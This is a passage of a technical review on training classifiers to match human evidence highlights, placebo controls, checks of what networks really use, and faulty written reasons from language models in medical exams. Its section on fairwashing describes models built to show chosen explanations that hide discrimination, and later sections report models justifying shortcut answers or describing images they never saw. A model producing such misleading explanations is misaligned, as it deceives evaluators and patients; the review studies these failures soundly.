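Kamp and colleagues trained four language models to match the attention weights in their last layer to highlighted words. They used 14 task settings from six datasets and trained each model three times per setting. The average F1 score rose in 6 of the 14 settings for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. This total of 27 out of 56 combinations is about what we would expect by chance. When they resampled the runs, the improvement was consistent in 10 of the 27, five of them with BERT.

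The most striking gain was in argument detection, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14% in relative terms on topics absent from the training data and by 1% on familiar topics. We would expect this pattern if highlights teach a model what an argument looks like rather than which words go with a topic. But none of the other three models gained on unfamiliar topics, and without a test using placebo highlights, we can't rule out that BERT's gain came from regularisation.

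Knowing in advance which highlights are worth training on would be useful. Kamp and colleagues expected the best results from highlights that suffice for the prediction, meaning those with a low sufficiency score. Across the six datasets, the correlation for BERT was in the expected direction (−0.49) but far from statistically significant. For individual texts, by contrast, models were generally right more often when the sufficiency score was high.

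Some of that reversal may come from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues illustrate the score with the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.10 on the full text, the score cannot exceed 0.10, but if it is 0.95, the score can reach 0.95. High scores would then occur mostly on texts that the model already classifies correctly. In any case, sufficiency is a poor way to choose which evidence to collect.

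They also compared two ways of merging annotators' highlights in HateXplain. Keeping every word that any annotator highlighted (the union) usually worked better than keeping only the words that all annotators highlighted (the intersection). For Pythia and ModernBERT, the union gave the best result of all 14 settings, while for BERT the intersection gave the worst. The union also contains more words, so a proper control would add random words to the intersection until it is the same size.

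*ER-Test* reports more favourable results. Joshi, Chan and colleagues trained a language model on short film reviews and tested it on other collections. When they trained its gradient-based attributions to match human highlights, accuracy on the original test set hardly changed (94.2% to 94.1%), but accuracy on long film reviews rose from 89.8% to 95.5%. They also trained on sentence pairs from e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, a more varied collection. The F1 score on MNLI rose from 46.2 to 55.3 with the best of 18 combinations of attribution method and loss.

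They also tested reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. The model got both the original and the edited version right in 81.5% of cases, up from 73.9%. This is better evidence than accuracy on a new collection, because an artifact that stays the same in both versions cannot produce two opposite answers. There was almost no such improvement for sentence pairs.

Other results in *ER-Test* make it less clear that the content of the highlights caused the gain. With labels only, accuracy on the long reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs, more than the whole gain. Adding more highlights did not reliably help either. Accuracy was 92.4% with a random 5% of the training texts highlighted, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. In another experiment, half an hour of highlighting, enough for only 16 texts out of 1,000, improved the model about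 as much as 24 hours of labelling. So few highlighted texts can hardly teach a model much about sentiment. The effect resembles that of Shrestha and colleagues' regulariser, which worked best on 1% of the data.

A word list did about as well as individual highlights on the long reviews (95.8%). The list still contains domain knowledge, so it is not a placebo. "Random" in *ER-Test* means that the researchers chose which texts to annotate at random, and the highlights in those texts were real.

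### A case where the content matters

The best evidence that content can matter comes from VisFIS, which Ying and colleagues compared with both a placebo and a regulariser. The pictures in CLEVR-XAI are computer-generated, so the evidence for each question is exact. The placebo replaces this evidence with fixed random regions, either for all four VisFIS losses or for one at a time. The regulariser hides a new random set of regions each time and trains the network to answer anyway. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

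| Training | Original test set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 36.8 |
| Regulariser, no evidence | 71.7 | 39.1 |
| VisFIS, correct evidence | 72.8 | 43.8 |
| VisFIS, random evidence throughout | 69.7 | 33.3 |
| Random for sufficiency only | 69.9 | 36.7 |
| Random for uncertainty only | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| Random for alignment only | 71.3 | 39.6 |
| Random for invariance only | 72.6 | 44.2 |

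Correct evidence beat random evidence by 10.5 points on the shifted test set, but this gap overstates the benefit because random evidence harms the network. The sufficiency loss trains the network to answer from the marked regions alone, and random regions often leave out the relevant object. The regulariser alone is a fairer baseline, and correct evidence beat it by 4.7 points. The total improvement over training on labels alone was 7.0 points, so the regulariser accounts for about a third of it, roughly the share that sparsity had in CREX's gain on the Kaggle reviews.

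The invariance loss worked just as well with random evidence as with expert evidence, so its benefit did not depend on the content of the evidence. The benefits of the sufficiency and alignment losses depended heavily on that content.

The gain also depends on how the researchers divided the questions between training and testing. On three other random divisions, VisFIS beat training on labels alone by 2.4 to 3.4 points instead of 7.0. With LXMERT, a stronger network, the gain was 1.1 points. On photographs with evidence from real people, VisFIS reached 31.2% on the shifted test set, against 29.3% for the regulariser and 27.5% for random evidence. HINT and self-critical reasoning did not significantly beat the better of the labels-only network and the regulariser on any dataset, which fits what Shrestha and colleagues found.

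Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility correlates with accuracy only when explanations are faithful. Across four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI, the network was right about 90% of the time when the explanation was both highly faithful and highly plausible, and about 12.5% of the time when it was faithful but implausible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that these trends may not be causal. Easy questions, for example, could produce both correct answers and plausible explanations.

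The argument helps explain why average agreement is a poor measure of success. VisFIS had the highest accuracy of the main versions compared, but its attributions agreed less with the correct evidence than those of the network trained on labels alone (a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29). Across the networks tested, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on the shifted one with a correlation of 0.86. Adding measures of whether the network used the evidence properly did not improve the prediction, so a developer can't use such measures in place of a shifted test set.

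### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) provides further evidence that content matters. In its tests of damaged masks, moving the masks to the wrong place lowered performance, especially on skin images with large masks, while shrinking them had very little effect. The paper advises developers to prioritize the quality of masks over their quantity. Du and colleagues' experiment with corrupted highlights also suggests that content matters.

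*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) compares masking words that a model's own attributions mark as suspicious with masking random words. It uses no human evidence. On the hardest new collection, performance fell by 0.244 with attribution-guided masking and by 0.261 with random masking. The paper concludes that random selection cannot replicate the signal in the attributions, but the difference is only about one standard deviation across runs.

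Other positive results rely on evidence from software. Hong and colleagues report that removing the explanation loss from ALIGN made it less accurate, and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better robustness on shifted photograph collections. The latter paper predicts that models that process both images and text will remove the need for human masks. If they do, developers will need placebo controls even more, since nobody will have checked the masks one by one.

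Results for written reasons are also mixed. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained reward models, which judge the output of language models, on human reasons as well as verdicts. Agreement with human reasons rose by 12.1% on the original kind of data but only 1.4% on another kind, while accuracy stayed about the same. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training on written reasons sometimes lowers performance. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) tested explanations in prompts, without any training, by replacing them with explanations written for other examples. Replacements from the same dataset had mixed effects, but those from other datasets consistently lowered accuracy.

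### A protocol

The choice of placebo determines what the comparison can show. Suppose a developer trains one X-ray classifier with outlines of diseased lung and, for the placebo, a second one with the outlines swapped between patients. Every swapped outline still lies over the lungs and excludes the metal marker in the corner. If the placebo works as well as the real outlines, the radiologist's work on individual films was unnecessary, but the knowledge that pneumonia is in the lungs may still have been essential. The developer could test whether it was by using outlines placed anywhere on the film.

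1. Train one network on labels alone and one with the expert evidence, giving both the same amount of training and tuning.
2. Train with evidence swapped between cases of the same class, and again with evidence of the same size and shape in random places. If only one class has expert evidence, keep it that way in the placebos. Tune λ separately for each.
3. Train with a plain regulariser, such as random masking or a sparsity penalty.
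4. Choose all settings without using the shifted test set.
5. Report accuracy on the training data, on an ordinary test set and on a shifted one, with separate figures for each class or type of question.
6. Repeat every version at least five times, and preferably ten. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points with three runs each and 0.9 with ten.
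7. Credit the expert evidence only with the margin by which it beats the best control.

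## Whether training changes the model or only its explanation

Even when expert evidence improves accuracy more than every placebo, a network's explanation may overstate how much the network relies on that evidence. An explanation can also highlight a feature the network never learned to use. Viviano and colleagues trained networks on artificial images with scrambled surroundings, so the networks could not learn the small square that served as the artifact. These networks classified new images well, yet their heatmaps still highlighted the square. Developers therefore have to test what a network uses separately from how its explanations look.

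### How a network can satisfy the loss

An explanation loss applies to one attribution method, the guided attribution, and every attribution method leaves out part of what the network computes. Training can therefore lower the explanation loss by changing only the part that the method covers. The classification loss favours this outcome because an artifact still helps predict the training labels.

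Attention in the last layer is an easy case. Suppose a film review contains the highlighted word "moving" and the name of a famous director, and the network has two attention layers. In the first, the position of "moving" takes 20% of its signal from the word itself and 80% from the director's name. In the second, the network puts all its attention on that position. The last-layer attention is 1 for "moving" and 0 for the name, so the explanation loss is zero, but most of the signal behind the prediction comes from the name. Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights along each path through the layers, gives 0.2 to "moving" and 0.8 to the name. (This ignores the connections that carry each position's signal forward unchanged, which rollout also counts.)

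Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a similar problem with the gradients of class scores. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same quantity to every score changes no prediction. Suppose an X-ray classifier gives "pneumonia" a score of 2*m* and "no pneumonia" a score of 0, where *m* is 1 if the film has a metal marker. If we add 3*l* − 2*m* to both scores, where *l* measures the cloudiness of the lung, they become 3*l* and 3*l* − 2*m*. The difference is still 2*m*, so the classifier still uses only the marker, but the gradient of the pneumonia score is now 3 for the lung and 0 for the marker. A penalty on that gradient outside the lung would be zero. Using the gradient of the difference between the two scores, as GradMask does, avoids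 this problem, as does using the gradients of log probabilities.

A gradient penalty also does not constrain how the output changes between training examples. Heo and colleagues show this with points on a plane, where only the horizontal position should determine the class. After training with the penalty, the boundary between the classes ran almost vertically past every training point but curved elsewhere, so the vertical position still affected predictions.

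*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* offers a partial remedy by penalising the largest gradient found within some distance of each training example, in a search that changes only the features the expert marked as irrelevant. For example, if the output is steep only when the marker feature is between 0.4 and 0.6, a search that moves the feature by up to 0.5 will find the steep part. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 51.7% with ordinary training, 63.0% with a penalty at the training examples alone, and 66.7% to 78.2% with three versions of the wider penalty. The simpler penalty also made the network insensitive to the lesion itself and lowered average accuracy across the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%, a side effect that the wider versions avoided.

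### Guided and unguided attributions compared

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz tested whether guiding one attribution changes the others. They trained a language model on 6,920 short extracts from film reviews while guiding last-layer attention, attention rollout or the gradient multiplied by the input. They repeated each version with 15 random seeds.

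They then scored the models with the guided attributions and with methods not used in training. Two of these methods are ALTI and DecompX. ALTI combines attention with the size of the signals and adds up the result over all layers. DecompX splits the signal at each position into contributions from the input words and follows them through the whole network. The agreement score is the chance, in per cent, that a random highlighted word has a higher attribution than a random unhighlighted one, so 50 means no preference.

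| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Attention guided, loss forced low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout guided, loss forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
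| Gradient × input guided, loss forced low | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

Guiding attention more than doubled attention's agreement score but didn't change DecompX's. ALTI's score rose by 5.5 points, but ALTI includes the last layer's attention, so a change in that layer alone could explain the rise. Ferreira and colleagues scored each layer separately and found that attention guidance had affected only the last one. They also compared how each method ranked the words in guided and ordinary models. For every method except the guided attention, the rankings differed about as much as they do between two ordinary models trained with different seeds.

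Guiding rollout in the usual way hardly changed even the rollout explanations. The researchers chose the settings by classification loss, and the explanation loss stayed at 0.064, twice the lowest value they could reach by training on the explanation loss alone. For attention, the gap was much smaller (0.040 against 0.030). Rollout is harder to guide because it depends directly on the attention weights in every layer, so changing only the last layer is not enough.

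Attention guidance improved the average F1 score on new collections. On long film reviews the score rose from 91.0 to 93.1, although the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points. On Yelp reviews of businesses the gain was smaller but more certain, from 94.4 to 95.1. The scores on long film reviews also varied less between seeds, which suggests that guidance mainly makes training less likely to produce a model that generalises badly. A plain regulariser might do the same. The unguided attributions give little evidence that the higher accuracy and better attention maps caused one another, though a developer who saw both might assume so.

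Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier analyses had concentrated on guided attributions. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* is a more recent example. Its method takes one of the 144 attention heads in the language model BERT, each of which computes its own set of attention weights, and trains it to match the highlights in HateXplain. It then measures agreement using that same head. The IoU-based F1 score is 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT, while accuracy is 0.696, compared with 0.690.

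The paper concludes that the model has learned to focus on the same evidence as the annotators. Deleting the words with the most attention lowers the predicted probability by 0.417 on average, so these words affect the model's predictions. But deleting ordinary BERT's own top words lowers its predicted probability by an average of 0.447, so we can't tell whether the highlighted words affect predictions more than they did before. The training did change the model's behaviour in some ways, since one fairness measure rose from 0.757 to 0.835 and another fell from 0.762 to 0.714.

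The results were nearly the same whichever head the researchers guided in the upper half of the network. They think this shows robustness, but it could also mean that any single head is easy to change without affecting much else. The results table gives LIME scores for several older models but not for the new one, whose scores would have helped to decide between these explanations.

### Forcing the whole network to comply

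To test the effect of matching the highlights as closely as possible, Ferreira and colleagues minimised the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to its lowest possible value. With attention as the guided attribution, the DecompX results still barely changed, and F1 on the original test set was 94.5, against 94.4 for ordinary training. The network could match the highlights almost perfectly without lowering F1, probably because the two objectives did not conflict.

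Guiding rollout raised agreement on every method, including DecompX, but this time F1 fell, from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original test set and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on the four new collections. Guiding gradient times input gave even worse results, with an average F1 of 75.8 on long film reviews and very large differences between seeds.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a stronger reliance on highlighted words does not seem to cause the gains on new data. The experiment supports this for their highlights, but these were an awkward training target. They were derived by a rule from older sentiment labels for phrases, and they cover 46% of the words in Kamp and colleagues' version of the same data. For rollout, the loss also pushes the network to give every highlighted word an equal share of the attribution. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from spreading attribution evenly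 over nearly half the text, much of which is unnecessary for the prediction. Penalising only attribution outside the highlights would be a fairer test of whether relying on evidence does harm.

Agreement did not help in choosing between models either, because across seeds, neither agreement on the original data nor on new reviews predicted F1 on new reviews. The new reviews included 50 from Yelp that the researchers annotated with a language model's help and then corrected by hand.

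The study covers one task and one pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that other tasks would give different results, but they did not test any. The task also has no known artifact, so attributions are the only evidence of what the models use, and unguided attributions can mislead too.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models and without strong extra assumptions, we cannot conclude that someone using integrated gradients or SHAP would beat random guessing at how the model responds to a changed input. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by averaging the effect of each over many combinations of the others. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 when the feature is 0 and 1 when the feature is 1. Integrated gradients must give the feature an attribution of 1, because the attributions add up to the change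 in output. But if the output rises to 2 halfway and is still falling when the feature reaches 1, a slight further increase in the feature would lower the output, despite the positive attribution.

### Planted artifacts

Dembinsky and colleagues tested behaviour directly by planting the artifacts themselves. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to sort the clothing into ten classes. The artifact was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, but in only 10% of the shifted test set, the rate expected by chance. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, using each of the four VisFIS objectives separately and all four together.

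They compared the trained networks' accuracy on the shifted test set, reliance on the clothing or the artifact, agreement with the outline of the clothing, and faithfulness. The figures below are for the convolutional network. The transformer led to similar conclusions about accuracy, reliance and agreement, though it started with higher accuracy and so had less room to improve.

Training on extra images that showed only the clothing gave the clearest gains in accuracy on the shifted test set, up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two objectives that constrain attributions raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Penalising confident predictions on images without the clothing rarely helped. No method helped much when the artifact was absent or only weakly linked to the class.

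These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's λ by accuracy on the shifted test set itself. The comparison between methods is more reliable, since every method had the same advantage.

To measure reliance, the researchers showed the networks images containing only the clothing or only the artifact, and subtracted the accuracy on the artifact from the accuracy on the clothing. Both accuracies matter as well as the difference, because the difference can improve while the network gets worse at recognising clothes. For example, if training lowers accuracy from 60% to 40% on clothing alone and from 90% to 50% on the artifact alone, the difference improves from −30 to −10 points.

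Training on clothing alone gave the clearest shift towards the clothing, mainly with the coloured square and with backgrounds strongly linked to the class. Some of the rise in accuracy on clothing alone may come from familiarity, because the test images have the same uniform filler around the object as the extra training images. The gains on the shifted test set don't have this problem, because its images are complete.

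The attribution results are similar to those of Ferreira and colleagues. Dembinsky and colleagues guided the plain input gradient, and agreement improved most for that method and the closely related SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It improved less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which all alter the input and record the output. An unguided attribution method can therefore still be too similar to the guided one to serve as an independent check.

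### Why a tint is harder to remove

Cutting out the clothing removes a coloured square in the corner completely and nearly all of the background. It doesn't remove a tint, which also covers the clothing, just as beam direction affects the whole of a chest X-ray. A network trained on the cut-out images can still use the garment's colour as a clue to its class.

Constraining the attributions doesn't solve this either. A network that averages the redness of the garment's pixels has all its attribution on the garment, so its loss for attribution outside the outline is zero. The two attribution objectives did better relative to the other methods on tinted images than on the other artifacts, but their gains were still small. Randomly varying the tint during training would be more direct, but the developer would first have to know that colour is the artifact.

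### Why faithfulness can fall as agreement rises

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues deleted pixels in steps of 5%, once starting with the most highlighted and once with the least. After each step they checked whether the prediction had changed. If a heatmap is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. The score adds up the differences between the two cases, giving the most weight to the early steps. The tenth of 20 steps, for example, counts a sixth as much as the first.

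In one case, the coloured square matched the class in 95% of the training images, and the convolutional network was trained with all four objectives together. Accuracy on the shifted test set rose, and the network relied more on the clothing and less on the square. The heatmaps also moved towards the clothing, but faithfulness fell for the attribution methods tested.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training changed the heatmap more than it changed the network. Suppose an ordinary network relies 90% on the square, and its heatmap puts 90% of the attribution there. After training, the network relies equally on the square and the clothing, but the heatmap puts 90% on the clothing. The network has improved, but its heatmap is now less accurate. In an equivalent medical case, a radiologist would see almost all the attribution on the lung and would not know that the marker still accounted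 for half the prediction.

The score may also favour networks that use a small artifact. If the square covers less than 5% of the image and the heatmap ranks it first, the first step removes all of it, and that step counts most towards the score. Clothing covers many more pixels, so even an accurate heatmap may need several steps to change the prediction. A fall in this score between two networks that use different features is therefore hard to interpret and is not a reason to prefer the network that uses the square.

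Training on clothing alone also lowered faithfulness in some cases where it improved behaviour. When the background matched the class in 95% of the training images, this training raised both accuracy on the shifted test set and reliance on the clothing, but lowered faithfulness on all six attribution methods.

Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that planted artifacts are simpler than real ones. They guided only the plain gradient, and they didn't tune the four objectives jointly, so the combination could probably do better. The images and networks are also small by current standards. The gains may differ in size on medical images, but cutting out the evidence should still work for a separate artifact and not for a tint, for the same reason.

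### Explanations designed to mislead

In these studies, any gap between explanation and behaviour was a side effect of training, but a developer can also create one deliberately. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained networks to produce very different explanations with only a slight loss of accuracy. Its own theoretical analysis finds that a network can reproduce any chosen explanation while giving the same class probabilities for all the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises similar work on LIME and SHAP, in which a model's explanations show no sign that it discriminates between groups of people.

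This work shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary explanation-matching training produces them. Still, an explanation loss rewards a similar combination of a chosen explanation and accurate predictions on the training data. Heatmaps from a developer are therefore not enough for others to judge its model, however well they agree with experts. Outside evaluators should ask for access to the model itself so that they can change its inputs and observe the predictions.

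### Checks to run after training

The first check is to compute attributions with methods that the training did not guide, including at least one from a different family than the guided method. Occlusion or SHAP is a better choice than SmoothGrad if the training guided plain gradients. If it guided last-layer attention, the check must include a method that covers every layer. Comparing two ordinary networks trained with different seeds shows how much attributions change without guidance.

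The attributions should explain probabilities, or differences between class scores, rather than a single class score. Srinivas and Fleuret give similar advice for deletion tests. At least five of the six methods in Dembinsky and colleagues' study explain the raw score of the predicted class, so adding the same quantity to every class score could have changed those attributions without changing any prediction.

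The second check uses inputs that contain only the evidence or only the suspected artifact. For the X-ray classifier, these could be the lungs on a uniform grey background and the metal marker on an otherwise grey film. The classifier should give the marker film the same probability of pneumonia as a plain grey one. These inputs are unlike anything a network normally receives, so more than one filler for the removed parts is worth trying. Kamp and colleagues got similar scores whether they deleted the unhighlighted words or masked them, but the choice of filler may matter more for images. If the model was trained on cut-out evidence, the test should use a different filler from the one used in training.

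The third check is accuracy on a shifted test set that was not used to choose λ. The table shows how to interpret some combinations of results, each compared with a network trained only on labels.

| Unguided attributions | Accuracy on the artifact alone | Accuracy on the shifted test set | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closer to the evidence | Unchanged | Unchanged | The training changed only the guided explanation |
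| Closer | Unchanged | Unchanged | The artifact overlaps the evidence, or the unguided methods have the same gap as the guided one |
| No closer | Lower | Higher | The network relies less on the artifact, but the attributions don't show it |
| Closer | Lower | Unchanged or lower | The network has partly given up the artifact without learning to use the evidence well |

In the third case the developer has a better classifier, but should not show its heatmaps to radiologists as the reasons for its predictions.

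## Language models that write out their reasons

Current language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. Asked about a chest X-ray, a model might write that a cloudy patch in the lower right lung suggests pneumonia. A radiologist can check whether the patch is there, whether it is a sign of pneumonia, and whether the diagnosis follows, which is much more than a heatmap allows. But the explanation is only more generated text, so the model could base its diagnosis on the metal marker in the corner and still write about the lung.

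Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, distinguish between what an explanation reveals about the model's computation and whether a correct explanation makes a correct answer more likely. Most studies of written reasons provide little evidence about the computation. They measure how often experts would accept the reasons, and sometimes whether their acceptance predicts accuracy.

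### Right answers with faulty reasons

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested four open models on the exam Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. They used 108 multiple-choice questions for which physicians had published comments on at least two options. The models had to give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Another language model, Llama 3.3, compared these reasons with the physicians' comments. The table shows how many correct answers came with at least one faulty reason for rejecting another option.

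| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers graded | With a faulty reason (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56 | 60 | 38 | 27–51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73 | 79 | 19 | 12–29 |
| MedGemma-27B | 67 | 72 | 15 | 9–25 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 67 | 13 | 7–24 |

In one case, MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, correctly diagnosed lung cancer in a former smoker whose fingertips had recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. But it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis, a classic cause of clubbing, on the grounds that the disease is "not usually associated" with it. The models were no less confident when their reasons were faulty, and the extra medical training made no significant difference to the rate of faulty reasons.

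These are small models, and they had to answer without first thinking step by step. No physician checked Llama's grading, and Llama sometimes misread reasons for rejecting negatively worded options, so the true rates may be lower. Asking for reasons changed the answers. Gemma's accuracy on the same questions was 77% when it only had to pick an option, so its explanations don't always account for the answers it gives when not asked for reasons.

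Physicians found a similar problem in an earlier model, GPT-4V. Jin, Chen and colleagues (*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, 2024) gave it 207 quiz questions about medical images. It answered 81.6% correctly, but 35.5% of those correct answers came with flawed reasoning. Each question had one physician grading it. Physicians found more flaws in specialties where they had answered more of the questions correctly themselves, which suggests that the others missed some.

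In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) report that their best model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis correctly about 95% of the time, but experts judged nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. But 85% of the patients in the full dataset had the disease, so a model that always diagnosed it would be right 85% of the time, and the experts graded explanations for only ten patients. In one setup, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each diagnosed all ten correctly, and the experts rated the reasoning fully correct for four. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, presents the 68% as the share of explanations that contain an error, whereas Maharana and colleagues describe it as a share of the reasoning text.

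A longer explanation has more chances to contain a mistake. If a model gives three reasons, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of its explanations will contain at least one error. Evaluators should therefore report the error rate per reason as well as per explanation. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), physicians labelled 305 segments of reasoning about 40 clinical cases. They judged 52% of the segments correct and 24% incorrect, and marked 23% as uncertain.

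Overall ratings of reasoning can look much better than the results of a search for errors. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on blood cancer cases in which the models had to request test results over three rounds. A language model graded the reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full, and 91% of the evaluations reached a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, but the best of the 32 models scored only 68% for accuracy. In the final round, the models obtained on average 26% of the available results, so their reasoning could be sound given the results they had and still omit a decisive test. More accurate models did tend to get better reasoning scores, with a correlation of 0.56, although the abstract describes the scores as "decorrelated from accuracy".

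In *Intelligence without intuition*, clinicians rated three models' reasoning about low-back pain as competent or proficient, but noted weaknesses in logical coherence and intuition.

Written reasons may also influence correct answers less than incorrect ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports an average faithfulness score across six models of 0.21 on correct clinical answers and 0.40 on incorrect ones. The paper suggests that models reach some correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language. A less worrying possibility is that a model already has the answer to an easy question before it writes anything.

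### Scoring reasons against experts' criteria

Expert grading is slow, so several benchmarks use a language model to compare explanations with material that experts prepared in advance. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts wrote out the reasoning for each question. This provides a detailed standard, but experts have to do the same work for every new question.

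Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, instead had experts settle on a list of criteria for each of seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. Scoring an explanation takes four steps:

1. A language model splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repeated ones.
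2. It rejects claims that the patient's data do not support or that don't help to explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to, and scores each group 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none.
4. Each claim receives the highest score of any group it belongs to. Rejected and unmatched claims receive 0. The final score is the average over all claims.

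An explanation for a high risk of sepsis might make five claims. A high temperature and a fast heart rate together match one criterion fully, so each scores 1. A vague remark about blood pressure partially matches another criterion and scores 0.5. The patient's age of 37 matches no criterion, and "visible distress" does not appear in the data, so both score 0. The average score is 0.5.

Like the share of attribution inside the evidence, this score falls when an explanation includes irrelevant reasons but not when it omits relevant ones. It would help to also report the fraction of applicable criteria that the explanation covers for each patient.

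Havaldar and colleagues scored six models current in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Across different ways of prompting, scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for identifying emotions in text but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. The criteria may account for some of this difference, because many describe warning signs, while a good explanation for a low-risk patient would mention normal readings. Scores had no consistent relationship with accuracy, so a developer has to measure both.

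The expert knowledge in such a benchmark also needs checking. For T-FIX, an AI research tool drafted the criteria, and the experts left about 90% of them unchanged. The draft may have been good, but people reviewing a list may also overlook things they would have included if they had written it.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 152 cases from three benchmarks in which the benchmark had marked GPT-5.6-Sol wrong on every attempt. They blamed the question, the reference answer or the automatic grader in 148 cases and the model in only four. The review covered final answers, and written reasoning leaves even more room for such mistakes. When a strong model's reasons conflict with the reference, an expert should therefore check both.

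### Quotations as evidence

Elbakian and Carton prefer explanations that quote the input. They imagine a moderation model that removes a comment praising a restaurant's barbecue because it contains a swear word. A written explanation that the comment uses the word as a personal attack could sound reasonable, but a moderator who sees the whole sentence quoted can tell that it attacks nobody.

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were asked to label texts and quote the supporting evidence, and their quotations were then compared with human highlights. The table gives GPT-4's average F1 score for agreement with the highlights.

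| Task | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking scientific claims | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Detecting personal attacks | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Comparing medical treatments | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Checking health claims | 0.37 | 0.29 |

On the first two tasks, poor agreement was a strong sign of a wrong answer. This is probably partly because some texts contain no evidence. If a comment attacks nobody, people highlight nothing, so anything the model quotes counts as an error. When GPT-4 was wrong about personal attacks, its main mistake was treating harmless text as evidence. It still quoted most of what people had highlighted (a recall of 0.92), but little of what it quoted was in their highlights (a precision of 0.18).

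A model may quote words that it didn't rely on. But when Elbakian and Carton deleted what people had highlighted in the scientific texts, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 63%, so many of its answers evidently depended on that evidence.

### Explanations of images

When a question includes an image, evaluators can require both the answer and the description of the visual evidence to be right. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4V describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer in separate sections. Among its correct answers, 27.2% had a flawed image description, 8.9% had flawed medical knowledge and 12.4% had flawed reasoning. GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, but it gave both a correct answer and a sound description on only about 59%, and a correct answer with all three sections sound on about 53%.

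Even a good description doesn't show that the model used the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models will describe images they were never given, including signs of disease, and score highly on medical image benchmarks without any images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) likewise found that leading models, including GPT-5, often answer correctly after the image is removed and invent convincing but flawed reasons.

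Removing or swapping the image is therefore an essential check. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tried both on 171 exam questions. Gemma answered 67.8% correctly with the right image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from another question. The image changed some answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Gemma answered 58% of the questions correctly under all three conditions, so these questions are of little use for testing whether it can use visual evidence. Researchers testing visual reasoning should leave such questions out or report them separately.

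### How people respond to written reasons

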